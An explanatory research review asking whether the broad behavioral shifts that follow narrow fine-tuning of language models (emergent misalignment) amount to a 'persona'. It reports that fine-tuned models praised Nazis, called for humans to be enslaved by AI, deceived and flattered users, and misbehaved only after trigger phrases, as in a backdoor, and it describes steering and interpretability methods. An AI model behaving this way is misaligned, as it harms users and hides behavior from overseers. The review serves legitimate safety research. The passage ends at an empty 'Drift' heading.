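# When a Cluster of Behavioral Shifts in a Language Model Counts as a Persona

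## What it means to call a behavioral shift a persona

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. During pretraining, developers train the network to continue text from a very large collection that includes books, news, forum threads and computer code. During post-training, they adjust it until it answers requests the way a helpful assistant would. Customers and researchers can then fine-tune it by supplying their own pairs of requests and replies, which an optimization procedure uses to adjust the network's weights so that each of those replies becomes more probable.

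Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow behavior often changes behaviors that no training example involved. Researchers tend to describe the result as a new persona, meaning roughly that the model now plays a different character by default. This shorthand is useful because anyone who knows what a character is like can guess how it will behave in other ways. But it may be wrong, since the same cluster of changes could come from a single quantity inside the network, a change in how the model writes, or a flaw in how researchers score it. Research groups also mean quite different things by "persona".

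### The insecure-code experiment

The question arose from work by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for help with a Python program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and no warning. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). When a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, the reply included "Humans should be enslaved by AI" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). Betley's group used the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data.

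The size of the effect depends on which questions are counted. On eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues selected, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. On a wider set of 48 preregistered questions, the rate was 6%, which is a better guide to how the model behaves in general. Most of its answers to both sets were not misaligned, so describing the model as having turned evil overstates the change. The Decoder also reports that models trained on only 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment.

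Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same user requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment, which is more striking for the second dataset because it trained the model to write the same insecure code. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the replies implied about the assistant, since malice isn't needed to explain them in the educational version.

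Dubiński and colleagues later repeated that control with GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and again found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. But when they added wording that resembled the training data to the same questions, mentioning class materials and legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added wording. So a benign request does suppress the general shift, but in at least one model some misalignment remained and appeared when the context resembled the training data.

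### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the most explicit explanation of why training a model on code might change its politics. To predict how a story or a forum quarrel continues, a network needs some model of whoever is speaking, including their aims, temperament and way of speaking. Pretraining therefore leaves it able to simulate many characters, which the paper calls "personas". Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and the network goes on predicting that character's replies.

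The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats training as an update on evidence. Let *c* stand for a candidate character that the Assistant might turn out to have, and let a training example pair a request *x* with a reply *y*. In the notation of Bayes' rule, the weight on each candidate after the example is

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) · P(*c*).

Training a model on a reply shifts weight toward characters who would probably have given it. A competent, honest helper rarely slips a vulnerability into code that a user asked for in good faith, but someone malicious, subversive or relentlessly sarcastic might. Training on such code therefore favors those characters, and the model becomes more likely to say the other things they tend to say. The educational control fits this account. When the user asks for insecure code, an honest helper would supply it too, so the reply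 is no longer evidence of malice.

The same reasoning applies to cases unrelated to harm. When Betley's group fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as though it were the nineteenth century, even giving the number of US states as 38. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to live in that century, and the model had learned this association from its training data.

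Marks and colleagues hold that training leaves a distribution over characters, which the contents of a conversation shift further, so the Assistant is not a single character who stays the same across contexts. They also don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI system does, or that the network always stays in character. These concessions are sensible, but they make the theory hard to refute, since it is compatible with a model that is vicious in one setting and courteous in the next.

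A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Persona Selection Model* argued that the theory could have explained the absence of emergent misalignment just as well, because most people who write insecure code are careless but well-meaning. A co-author replied that the training data don't look like carelessness, since the model only ever fills in a few lines of a template and those lines always contain a vulnerability. The co-author added that malice need only become more likely than it was in the original model.

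The reply seems right about the direction of the shift but less convincing about its size. A careless programmer would occasionally write a safe line by accident, so thousands of unsafe ones without exception do point to intent. But taken literally, that much evidence should outweigh any prior, and the model should play the villain nearly all the time. It gave misaligned answers to only 6% of the registered questions. Perhaps villains are often polite, or an ordinary question pulls the weight back toward the ordinary Assistant. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have predicted 6% from either. The commenter still has a point that predictions would be worth more than explanations after the fact, although even the commenter admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

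### Four definitions and their verdicts

For Marks and colleagues a persona is any character that the network can simulate. Others use the word more strictly, or much more loosely.

The strictest definition of a persona comes from philosophy. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entities in a language model, if any, might count as minds. For that purpose, they define personas as stable dispositional profiles that an observer can identify again on another occasion and interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. This excludes many characters that a model can play, because no stable profile lies behind them. It also excludes stable profiles that make no psychological sense.

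Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), an OpenAI team working on emergent misalignment, needed a definition that was easier to apply. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* defines a persona as a consistent "behavioral, epistemic and/or stylistic quality" that a model's responses tend to show as a result of its training and context, so a consistent way of writing is enough. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, use an even broader definition that accepts any consistent pattern of behavior that one can describe briefly in natural language, such as "unsafe". They wanted to predict how often a trained behavior would appear on new topics, so they needed something they could count. Under their definition, a persona amounts to the fraction of sampled replies that a judge model marks as showing it.

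In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish character from persona. Character is the lasting inner disposition that a model acquires in training, and persona is its outward expression, which a given prompt may bring out or leave dormant. Under these definitions, a model can have a malicious character and still pass every ordinary test, as did the models they fine-tuned to misbehave only after a trigger phrase.

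To see how much hangs on the choice, take four hypothetical models and ask whether each has a persona.

| Model | Beckmann and Butlin | Wang and colleagues | Mukherjee and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unsafe advice on every topic, otherwise unchanged | Doubtful: one trait, hardly a character | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a lasting disposition produces the advice |
| Swears constantly, with the same advice and values as before | No | Yes, a stylistic quality | Yes, "profane" is a brief description | Yes, in a thin sense |
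| Turns malicious only after a trigger phrase | Yes, if the same character returns each time | Yes, in that context | Depends on how many test prompts contain the trigger | The persona comes and goes, the character stays |
| Plays a villain because the user asked | No, unless a stable profile lies behind it | Yes, for that conversation | Yes, while it lasts | No, the villainy expresses no trained disposition |

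The insecure-code model easily qualifies as having a persona under the looser definitions. Beckmann and Butlin also count its "evil" persona, because it recurs without anyone asking for it. Their standard, though, requires more than a rate of harmful answers. One would also want to know whether those answers fit together as the views of a single character, and whether the same character reappears.

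This report uses "persona" in a sense close to theirs, to mean a stable pattern of dispositions that recurs across contexts and can be read as one character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A trait is a single disposition, such as sycophancy, with its own scale. A role is a character that the model plays on request, possibly without any change to its deeper dispositions. The strict sense of "persona" is more useful here because a behavioral shift can fail to meet it. If being unsafe were enough to make a persona, finding that a model had become unsafe would leave nothing further to test.

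Some scholars would reject any attempt to separate a persona from a manner of speaking. *Back in Style* (2026) draws on sociolinguistics, where speakers adopt stances toward their topic and listeners, and repeated stances become a style. On this view, the persona consists entirely of that style. One of the paper's examples is a man who becomes a "gay diva" among close friends through choices such as falsetto. Work on model internals lends this view some support. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks the Assistant and several role-play characters down into internal features, and the features that characterize each figure involve tone as well as subject matter. The sociolinguists may well be right about people performing a social type. But the distinction matters in practice for a fine-tuned model, because users can tolerate rudeness far more easily than a recommendation to take a dangerous dose.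 A persona usually brings a style with it, so the test is whether any other behavioral shift remains when the style is held fixed.

### Activations, directions and steering

The rival explanations mostly concern what happens inside the network. A model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer until it can predict the next word. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations. In Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the list has 4,096 numbers after each of the 94 layers. One can treat such a list as a point **h** in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

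A vector **v** of length one can represent a direction in that space. The dot product **h** · **v** measures how far the activation **h** lies along that direction. Some directions track things that people have words for, such as whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. The usual way to find one is to average the activations over replies that show a trait, then subtract the average over replies to the same prompts that don't show it.

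Once researchers have a direction **v**, they can use it to change the model's activations. Steering replaces **h** with **h** + α**v** while the model writes, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Projecting out replaces **h** with **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**, which removes the part of the activation that lay along the direction. Beckmann and Butlin point out that steering is close to fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, a common form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, which can learn to add a fixed vector **b** to every activation. If **b** equals α**v**, fine-tuning and steering are the same operation. Researchers would have to measure whether a particular fine-tuning run did this.

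Subtracting averages only finds directions that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder casts a wider net. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum,

**h** ≈ **d**₀ + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

in which nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any given word. Each term is a latent: a unit with its own direction **d** and a strength *f* that shows how active it is. Wang and colleagues trained one with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o and ranked the latents by how much more active they became after fine-tuning on bad data. Then they steered with the leading candidates and read the documents that activated the most effective ones. The latent with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" latent.

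People name the latents after reading examples, and the names can include an interpretation. Several other latents near the top of the list respond to sarcasm and satire. Wang and colleagues call three of these "sarcastic persona" latents because they seem to track someone consistently acting as a sarcastic character. A skeptic could read the same documents as sharing a sarcastic register rather than a character.

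### Rival readings of the same cluster

Suppose a fine-tuned model has become more hostile, more dishonest and more eager for power all at once. If a persona explains this, the traits that shift should fit together in a recognizable character. The shifts should appear on topics far from the training data and persist after controlling for wording or changing the question format. If the model describes itself, the description should roughly match its behavior.

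If one direction explains the whole cluster, steering the original model along it should reproduce every change, and projecting it out of the fine-tuned model should undo them. Two models that match on hostility should also match on dishonesty and everything else in the cluster, whatever data they were trained on, because all of these behaviors would depend on one number, how far the model has shifted along that direction. Wang and colleagues found that this prediction fails in GPT-4o. Models trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice, while models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violations of privacy. A single direction may still account for most of the effect, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

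On the style reading, the fine-tuned model has picked up a voice, perhaps that of an internet troll or a satirist, and the judge wrongly scores that voice as malicious. The measured shift should shrink when someone rewrites the answers in neutral prose without changing their content. It should also be weak on tests where wording doesn't matter, such as choosing between actions.

The remaining possibility is that nothing like a disposition has changed. The model may be reproducing surface statistics of its training text, in which case the odd behavior should increase as the prompt comes to resemble that text. Insecure-code models do give more misaligned answers when the prompt asks for output in the form of code. The measurement may also be at fault. Graders use different criteria, so the same model can receive different misalignment rates. The grader that Wang and colleagues used, for example,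 does not count a bare wish for more power as misaligned. Damaged models can also score as misaligned. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on various sets of human-written data, misalignment scores rose together with incoherence, and they fell below 1% once the team set a limit on incoherence.

Questionnaires are prone to response bias, a tendency to answer in one way regardless of the question. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code, the control, raised the figure to 48%, so more than half of the rise also occurred with harmless data and may reflect response bias rather than a change of outlook.

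Two further accounts could apply to any of these cases. The first is that fine-tuning removes something and adds nothing new. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the insecure-code model has lost its inhibitions and moved back toward the underlying text predictor. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the GPT-4o effect, with deception up by 23.1 percentage points, and found that models that started out better aligned lost more of their alignment, which fits this account. It also notes that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. The best evidence against this account comes from Wang and colleagues, who had access to a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. If lost inhibitions were the whole explanation, that version should have been broadly misaligned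 from the start. It scored 7%, mostly from a few narrow habits, and became broadly misaligned only after fine-tuning on incorrect answers.

On the other account, Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanism a network uses to tell characters apart, perhaps in addition to shifting the Assistant toward a darker one. Across four model families, their measure of how consistently a model answers the same question in the same role fell by 75% on average after insecure-code training. It also fell by 60% after secure-code training, so much of the damage occurs even without harmful training data. Still, if they are right, part of what looks like a new character is a reduced ability to keep any character steady, which counts against a persona under the strict definition.

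A persona is a pattern in what a model does, and a direction is a mechanism that might produce such a pattern, so the two descriptions don't compete. Both can be true of one model, just as a person can be drunk and have a certain blood alcohol level. Beckmann and Butlin treat some directions as switches that open up broad repertoires of behavior, and they ask whether personas occupy regions in a space that several such directions span. A persona might also depend on many directions, so failing to find a single controlling one would be little evidence against it. Finding one wouldn't be strong evidence for a persona either. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite showed that one direction in a middle layer can control whether a model refuses requests, but turning it up only makes the model refuse more, which is a single trait rather than a character.

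## Whether one behavior carries across contexts

The most basic test of a persona is to ask the model about topics that its fine-tuning data never covered (out-of-domain) and compare the answers with those on the training topic (in-domain). If a model fine-tuned on dangerous medical advice then gives dangerous medical advice, the training data explains this without a persona. The idea of a persona becomes useful only if the model also gives dangerous advice on other topics, such as telling people to rewire a kitchen with the power on, because a reckless character would be reckless about more than medicine.

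A few alarming answers are weak evidence that a behavior carries across topics, because a model samples its replies at random and will occasionally produce almost anything. If one disposition lies behind the answers on every topic, the rate of bad answers on a new topic should depend in some regular way on the rate on the training topic. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for that dependence.

### From one topic to another

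The researchers fine-tuned five fairly small open models: two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Llama 3, OLMo 3, and Falcon Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Some runs used unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. In one training example, a novice skateboarder asks which trick to try first, and the assistant recommends stair sets, "the bigger the better", without protective gear. Other runs used sycophantic replies, in which the assistant enthusiastically agrees with a user's mistaken belief about law or medicine.

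The group then asked the unsafe models about cooking, cybersecurity, home repair and social life, and the sycophantic models about finance, security and sports. A judge model marked which answers showed the behavior, and the elicitation rate is the share that did. The group varied the training settings to get a wide spread of rates, including the learning rate, which ranged over a factor of a million. Some runs barely changed the model, and others made it answer unsafely almost every time.

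Each run yields an in-domain rate *p*ᵢₙ and an out-of-domain rate *p*ₒᵤₜ for every new topic. For a given pair of topics, the rates approximately satisfy

Φ⁻¹(*p*ₒᵤₜ) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(*p*ᵢₙ).

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point *z*. Its inverse Φ⁻¹, the probit transform, turns a rate back into a point on the curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The transform is needed because a straight line drawn through raw rates eventually goes below 0% or above 100%, which is impossible for a rate. It also stretches the ends of the scale, so a change from 97% to 99% is much larger on the transformed scale than a change from 50% to 52%. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% would become infinite, so the group computes each rate as (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1), where *k* of the *n* answers show the behavior.

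The slope β measures how strongly the new topic follows the training topic, and α shifts the whole line up or down. If β is 1 and α is 0, the model behaves on the new topic exactly as it does on the old one. For medicine and home repair, the slope came out between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on the judging method. Taking 0.6 as the slope and, purely for illustration, −0.5 as the intercept gives these predictions:

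| Unsafe answers on medicine | Φ⁻¹ of that rate | After multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.5 | Predicted unsafe answers on home repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |

### How good the predictions are

When Mukherjee and colleagues pooled all five models, the line had an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 topic pairs in their main analysis. R² is 1 when a line accounts for all the variation in the data and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. Surprisingly, models of different sizes and families shared roughly the same line. Low-rank adaptation and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, hardly changed the slope. They reduced unsafe answers on other topics mainly by weakening what the model learned about medicine.

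However, a good pooled fit is easy to get when the runs range from no learning to nearly complete learning, because any two rates that rise together will then fit a line fairly well. Predicting a model left out of the fit is harder. The group fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice, and in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviors, so the 61% in the table means roughly 50% to 70%, which is still informative.

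OLMo 3 was the main exception. After training on extreme sports, its slope for medicine was 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. For sports and cooking, the held-out R² was −6.81 even though the error was a modest 14 points, because the rates on cooking barely varied. The method also requires measured rates from other models on a new topic before it can fit a line, so it can't predict which untested topics a behavior will reach.

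The rates depend heavily on the scoring rubric, but the slopes stay similar. When the group scored the same answers with the rubric from the original insecure-code experiment, the share that counted as bad fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. By the group's own rubric, models trained on bad medical advice gave unsafe answers about home repair 34 to 96 percentage points more often than models trained on good medical advice, but by the older rubric the difference was at most 10 points. So the behavior that spreads is mostly bad advice, much of which isn't blatant enough to count as malice.

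The regularity isn't unique to personas either. The formula comes from earlier research on classification, where accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new kinds of data. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer reading-comprehension questions, its scores on other kinds of text and in other languages also lay near straight lines, but that doesn't mean the model acquired the character of a good reader. So although a persona should produce a predictable rate, such a rate is only weak evidence of a persona.

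### Training only some of the layers

The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest of the network. For medicine and home repair, training the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63 and training the last three gave 0.37. Late-layer training produced the lower slope in all ten pooled comparisons for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models.

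A shallower slope doesn't guarantee fewer unsafe answers, because the intercept could be higher. The group therefore matched runs whose unsafe rates on the training topic were within two percentage points of each other, and compared their rates on other topics. Over all 1,450 comparisons, late-layer training lowered the rate on other topics by a median of only 2 points, but many of those runs had learned very little. In the 376 comparisons where both models were unsafe at least half the time on the training topic, the median reduction was 28 points, and late-layer training gave the lower rate 94% of the time. Most of the data come from one Qwen model, so the size of the effect in other models is less certain.

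This is awkward for anyone who infers a persona from the training data alone. Two copies of a model can study the same examples and end up equally reckless about medicine, yet one is much less reckless about everything else. The examples are the same evidence about the Assistant's character in both cases, so the update described in the persona selection model can't by itself explain the difference. It has to matter which parts of the network absorb the lesson. A behavior can be mostly a local habit after one run and a broad change after another, and the in-domain rate won't reveal which. (The reading-comprehension scores showed the same dependence on depth, so again it isn't specific to character.)

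For sycophancy, by contrast, early-layer and late-layer training gave nearly the same line, close to *p*ₒᵤₜ = *p*ᵢₙ, which means that the models flattered users about finance roughly as often as about law. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that sycophancy generalizes more easily. Similarly, when Su and colleagues trained models on a single domain and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including career advice and car maintenance, sycophancy and confident fabrication carried over much more strongly than an "evil" character did.

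The form of the examples may also help agreement with false beliefs carry over to new subjects. In training, a user introduces himself and states a false belief. If the test questions have the same form, the model can agree without knowing anything about the subject. Unsafe advice is harder to transfer because the model has to work out what would be dangerous in each new field.

### Distance from the training data

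In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a prompt's resemblance to the training data explains most of emergent misalignment. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot users and measured each one's distance from the training data, using the model's activations before fine-tuning. The distance was one minus the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

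Those correlations are somewhat inflated because the group averaged prompts in bins of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model, although the pattern held across many layers. When the group rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

To test the persona explanation directly, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Distance predicted harmfulness in the fine-tuned models (average correlation −0.75) but not in the prompted ones (−0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona.

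The average for prompted models masks wide variation. Individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and for OLMo the evil prompt produced the same downward trend as fine-tuning. A model prompted to be evil is also playing a role on request, and the request applies equally to every question. Still, the result counts against a wholesale switch, in which a new character takes over every conversation. But it is compatible with the persona selection model, in which the conversation shifts the weight on each character, so a gradient alone doesn't distinguish the view of Marks and colleagues from that of Li's group.

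### How much consistency is enough

Hardly any fine-tuned model misbehaves all the time, so requiring strict consistency would rule out nearly all personas. It would also rule out most human personalities. According to *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), the psychologist William Fleeson found that stable differences between people typically account for only 20–40% of the variance in trait-related behavior. The rest comes from the same person acting differently on different occasions. Fleeson therefore treated a trait as a distribution of behavior, with a characteristic center and spread.

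*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes the idea as

*Y* = τ + *s*(*X*) + ε,

where *Y* is the behavior, τ a stable level, *s*(*X*) the response to situation *X*, and ε noise. The decomposition is useful for language models because one misalignment rate can arise in very different ways. A model that gives a harmful answer one time in five, whatever the question, has a raised τ. Another might answer harmfully every time on a fifth of the topics and never on the others, and then *s*(*X*) does all the work. Researchers can separate the two by sampling the same prompt repeatedly. Noise is certainly part of the picture: Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found higher harmful-response rates in every model when they took the worst of ten answers instead of one.

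*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) counts a feature of an agent's behavior as a trait only if its reliability is at least 0.70, it is at least as consistent across tasks as human traits are across situations (where correlations rarely exceed 0.30), and differences between models explain at least 10% of the variance. These are reasonable minimums for a trait, but they seem low for a persona, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question a thousand times and average out noise that psychologists usually can't remove.

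Triggers are the hardest case. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25%, and it was 22% even for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. In another experiment, the training data were recipes, with poison only in the fish dishes. The model was harmless when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

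Models can learn to confine misaligned behavior to a trigger even without harmless examples in their training data. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to reply between two tags. With the instruction, 12–23% of their answers were misaligned, and without it 0–1% were. Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in the one model he tested, so the exact wording mattered but wasn't essential. The separation was weaker for harmful financial advice, where 6–16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction.

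A model whose behavior shifts only in response to a cue fails the transfer test if the experimenter varies the topic and leaves out the cue, but it can pass if the cue is present. Dubiński and colleagues report that the triggered behavior is broad, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception on subjects unrelated to the training data, and they use the term "conditional personas". The term seems right if the same recognizable character returns each time. The clearest example is a model trained on 90 innocuous answers that match Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, all in one distinctive format and mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model normally says it is ChatGPT, but in that format it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name, and it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. An experimenter who doesn't know the cue has no obvious way to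 find it, so failing to see the behavior on new topics is weaker evidence than seeing it.

### Persona-model collapse

All of this assumes that behavior spreads because the model has acquired something. Costa and Vicente's rival account, persona-model collapse, is that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. Their moral questionnaire provides two measures of this. The model gives ten ratings for each character *p* and question *q*, with mean μ_pq and standard deviation σ_pq.

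- Moral susceptibility, *S*, is the standard deviation of μ_pq across characters, averaged over questions. It is high when the choice of character makes a big difference to the answers.
- Moral robustness, *R*, is 1 divided by the average σ_pq. It is high when the same character gives the same answer each time.

Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, insecure-code training raised *S* by 70% on average. *R*, the consistency measure mentioned earlier, fell by 75% after insecure-code training and 60% after secure-code training. Because *R* is a reciprocal, repeated answers became about four times and two and a half times as scattered, respectively. The kind of scatter also differed, with GPT-4o's answers to the same question in the same role spanning at least four points of the six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure training, 2 after secure training and none before either.

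The rise in *S* is harder to interpret than the fall in *R*. It would normally mean that the characters had moved further apart, which is odd for a model that can no longer tell them apart. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to coarseness, because the differences between characters become crude and large once ratings pile up at 0 and 5. That is plausible, but a habit of choosing extreme answers would produce the same rise without any damage to the characters. Costa and Vicente's best response to this objection is a control in which GPT-4o took a personality questionnaire. *S* rose by 88% after insecure training and by 1% after secure training, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't cause the rise.

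The averages also depend on which models are included. In an earlier version, Costa and Vicente reported smaller changes, a 55% rise in *S* and a 65% fall in *R*, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in place of one of the Qwen models. They later excluded DeepSeek because both kinds of fine-tuning made it answer most open questions with code. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion also removed a model whose *S* had barely moved.

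There is better evidence that a simple swap of characters isn't the whole explanation. When the original models played eight unpleasant characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer, their ratings for care and fairness dropped. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly and mostly raised their other ratings toward the same level, a pattern none of the eight characters showed. General incompetence doesn't explain this pattern either, because none of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a standard knowledge test.

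Collapse probably explains more of the shift in some models than in others. It could make a model erratic enough to give misaligned answers 6% of the time. But it's a poor explanation for Mukherjee's most strongly trained models, which gave unsafe advice about home repair nearly every time, because an erratic model would sometimes be too cautious instead.

### One trait is still one trait

Even perfect transfer across contexts would not settle whether a model has a persona in the strict sense. A model that flatters users about law, medicine, finance and sports has one trait in every context, but whether it also lies, seeks power or holds odd opinions cannot be inferred from how often it flatters. Unsafe advice is similarly ambiguous, because a malicious adviser, a careless one and an overconfident one could all give it at the same rate on every topic.

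In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They dropped every test item on the same subject as the training data and paired nearly every harmful dataset with a benign one that used the same prompts. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment had quite different profiles across the eight behaviors. Testing a single behavior topic by topic can't detect such differences, and it doesn't measure spillover, the change in one trait when training targeted another.

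## Whether different traits move together

A new persona should change more than one of a model's traits. To test this, researchers have to change one trait on purpose and then measure all the others.

### The spillover matrix

Earlier studies had documented such side effects one at a time. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured them systematically in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised one trait at a time in a model, by prompting or training, and then scored the altered model on every trait. The results form a grid with a row for each trait raised and a column for each trait scored, and each cell holds the change in the scored trait. The diagonal cells, where the two traits are the same, show whether the intervention worked. The other cells measure spillover, and with 24 traits there are 552 of them.

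A judge model gives each answer a score *s* from 0 to 100. The researchers turn the score into a proportion, *q* = (*s* + 0.5)/101, and take its log-odds, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). They average the log-odds over all the test prompts for trait B and divide by σ_B, the standard deviation of the log-odds across individual prompts, for the original model and its altered versions. Call the result *Z*_B. Then

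*S*(A → B) = *Z*_B(model after raising A) − *Z*_B(model before).

An *S* of 0.5 means that the answers moved, on average, half a standard deviation toward more of trait B.

Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, much as the probit transform does. If every answer's score rises from 20 to 40, the log-odds rise by 0.97, but if every score rises from 1 to 5, they rise by 1.34. A spillover onto a rare trait like spitefulness that is large in log-odds may therefore be barely noticeable to someone reading the answers.

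### Four ways of raising 24 traits

Hunter's group took the traits it studied from personality psychology and AI safety. Some are plainly virtues, such as cooperation and caring about the user, or vices, such as spitefulness and narcissism. Others are harder to classify, such as a taste for risk, a readiness to claim sentience, or a preference for rule-based ethics.

The group raised each trait in four ways:

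- A system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, told the model to show the trait.
- In-context learning put eight example answers that showed the trait in front of each question.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 50 such examples, most of them written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- Reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers and used the judge's score for the trait as the reward, so that high-scoring answers became more probable.

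The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (the same network before post-training) and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods and the other two went through three each, for a total of 240 runs.

Badly chosen questions could create false spillover between traits. If the questions about narcissism also invited boasts about superhuman intelligence, scores for both traits would rise together whatever the model was like. So the group scored every reference answer on all the other traits' scales and replaced questions that also separated high from low on several unintended traits. The judge also discarded answers that gave no evidence about the trait being measured.

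The group excluded 24 of the 240 runs because the target trait hardly changed. The failures in supervised fine-tuning mostly involved kindness. Neither post-trained model became noticeably more agreeable or more caring toward users or animals, presumably because both already scored near the top on these traits. The grid therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a kind model becomes kinder.

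Changing one trait also changed others, but by much less. Across the successful runs, an untargeted trait typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one (median ratio 0.27). These runs include 21 that lowered a trait instead of raising it. The ratio stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 for every method and model type. Runs that changed the targeted trait more also tended to change the other traits more (rank correlation 0.45).

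The 0.27 overstates the coupling somewhat. It averages the size of each change, ignoring its sign, so random errors add to it instead of canceling out. The group also ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so there is no direct way to tell a small real effect from chance.

### Agreement between models and between methods

If spillover is systematic, one model's grid should resemble another's. Hunter and colleagues compared grids by the rank correlation of their off-diagonal cells.

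| Method | Agreement with the same method on other models | Agreement with supervised fine-tuning on the same model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| In-context learning | 0.54 | 0.67 on the base model, 0.16 on Qwen3.5-9B |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.71 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The study's best predictor of how fine-tuning on a trait such as narcissism will change one model is how it changed the other two, with an agreement of 0.71. That is respectable for models that differ so much in size and origin. However, all three models learned from the same example answers, so any incidental feature of those answers, such as an overconfident tone, would shift every model the same way and raise the agreement.

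Which traits move together can depend on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can raise the same trait in the same model but leave its other traits at quite different levels.

### Drift

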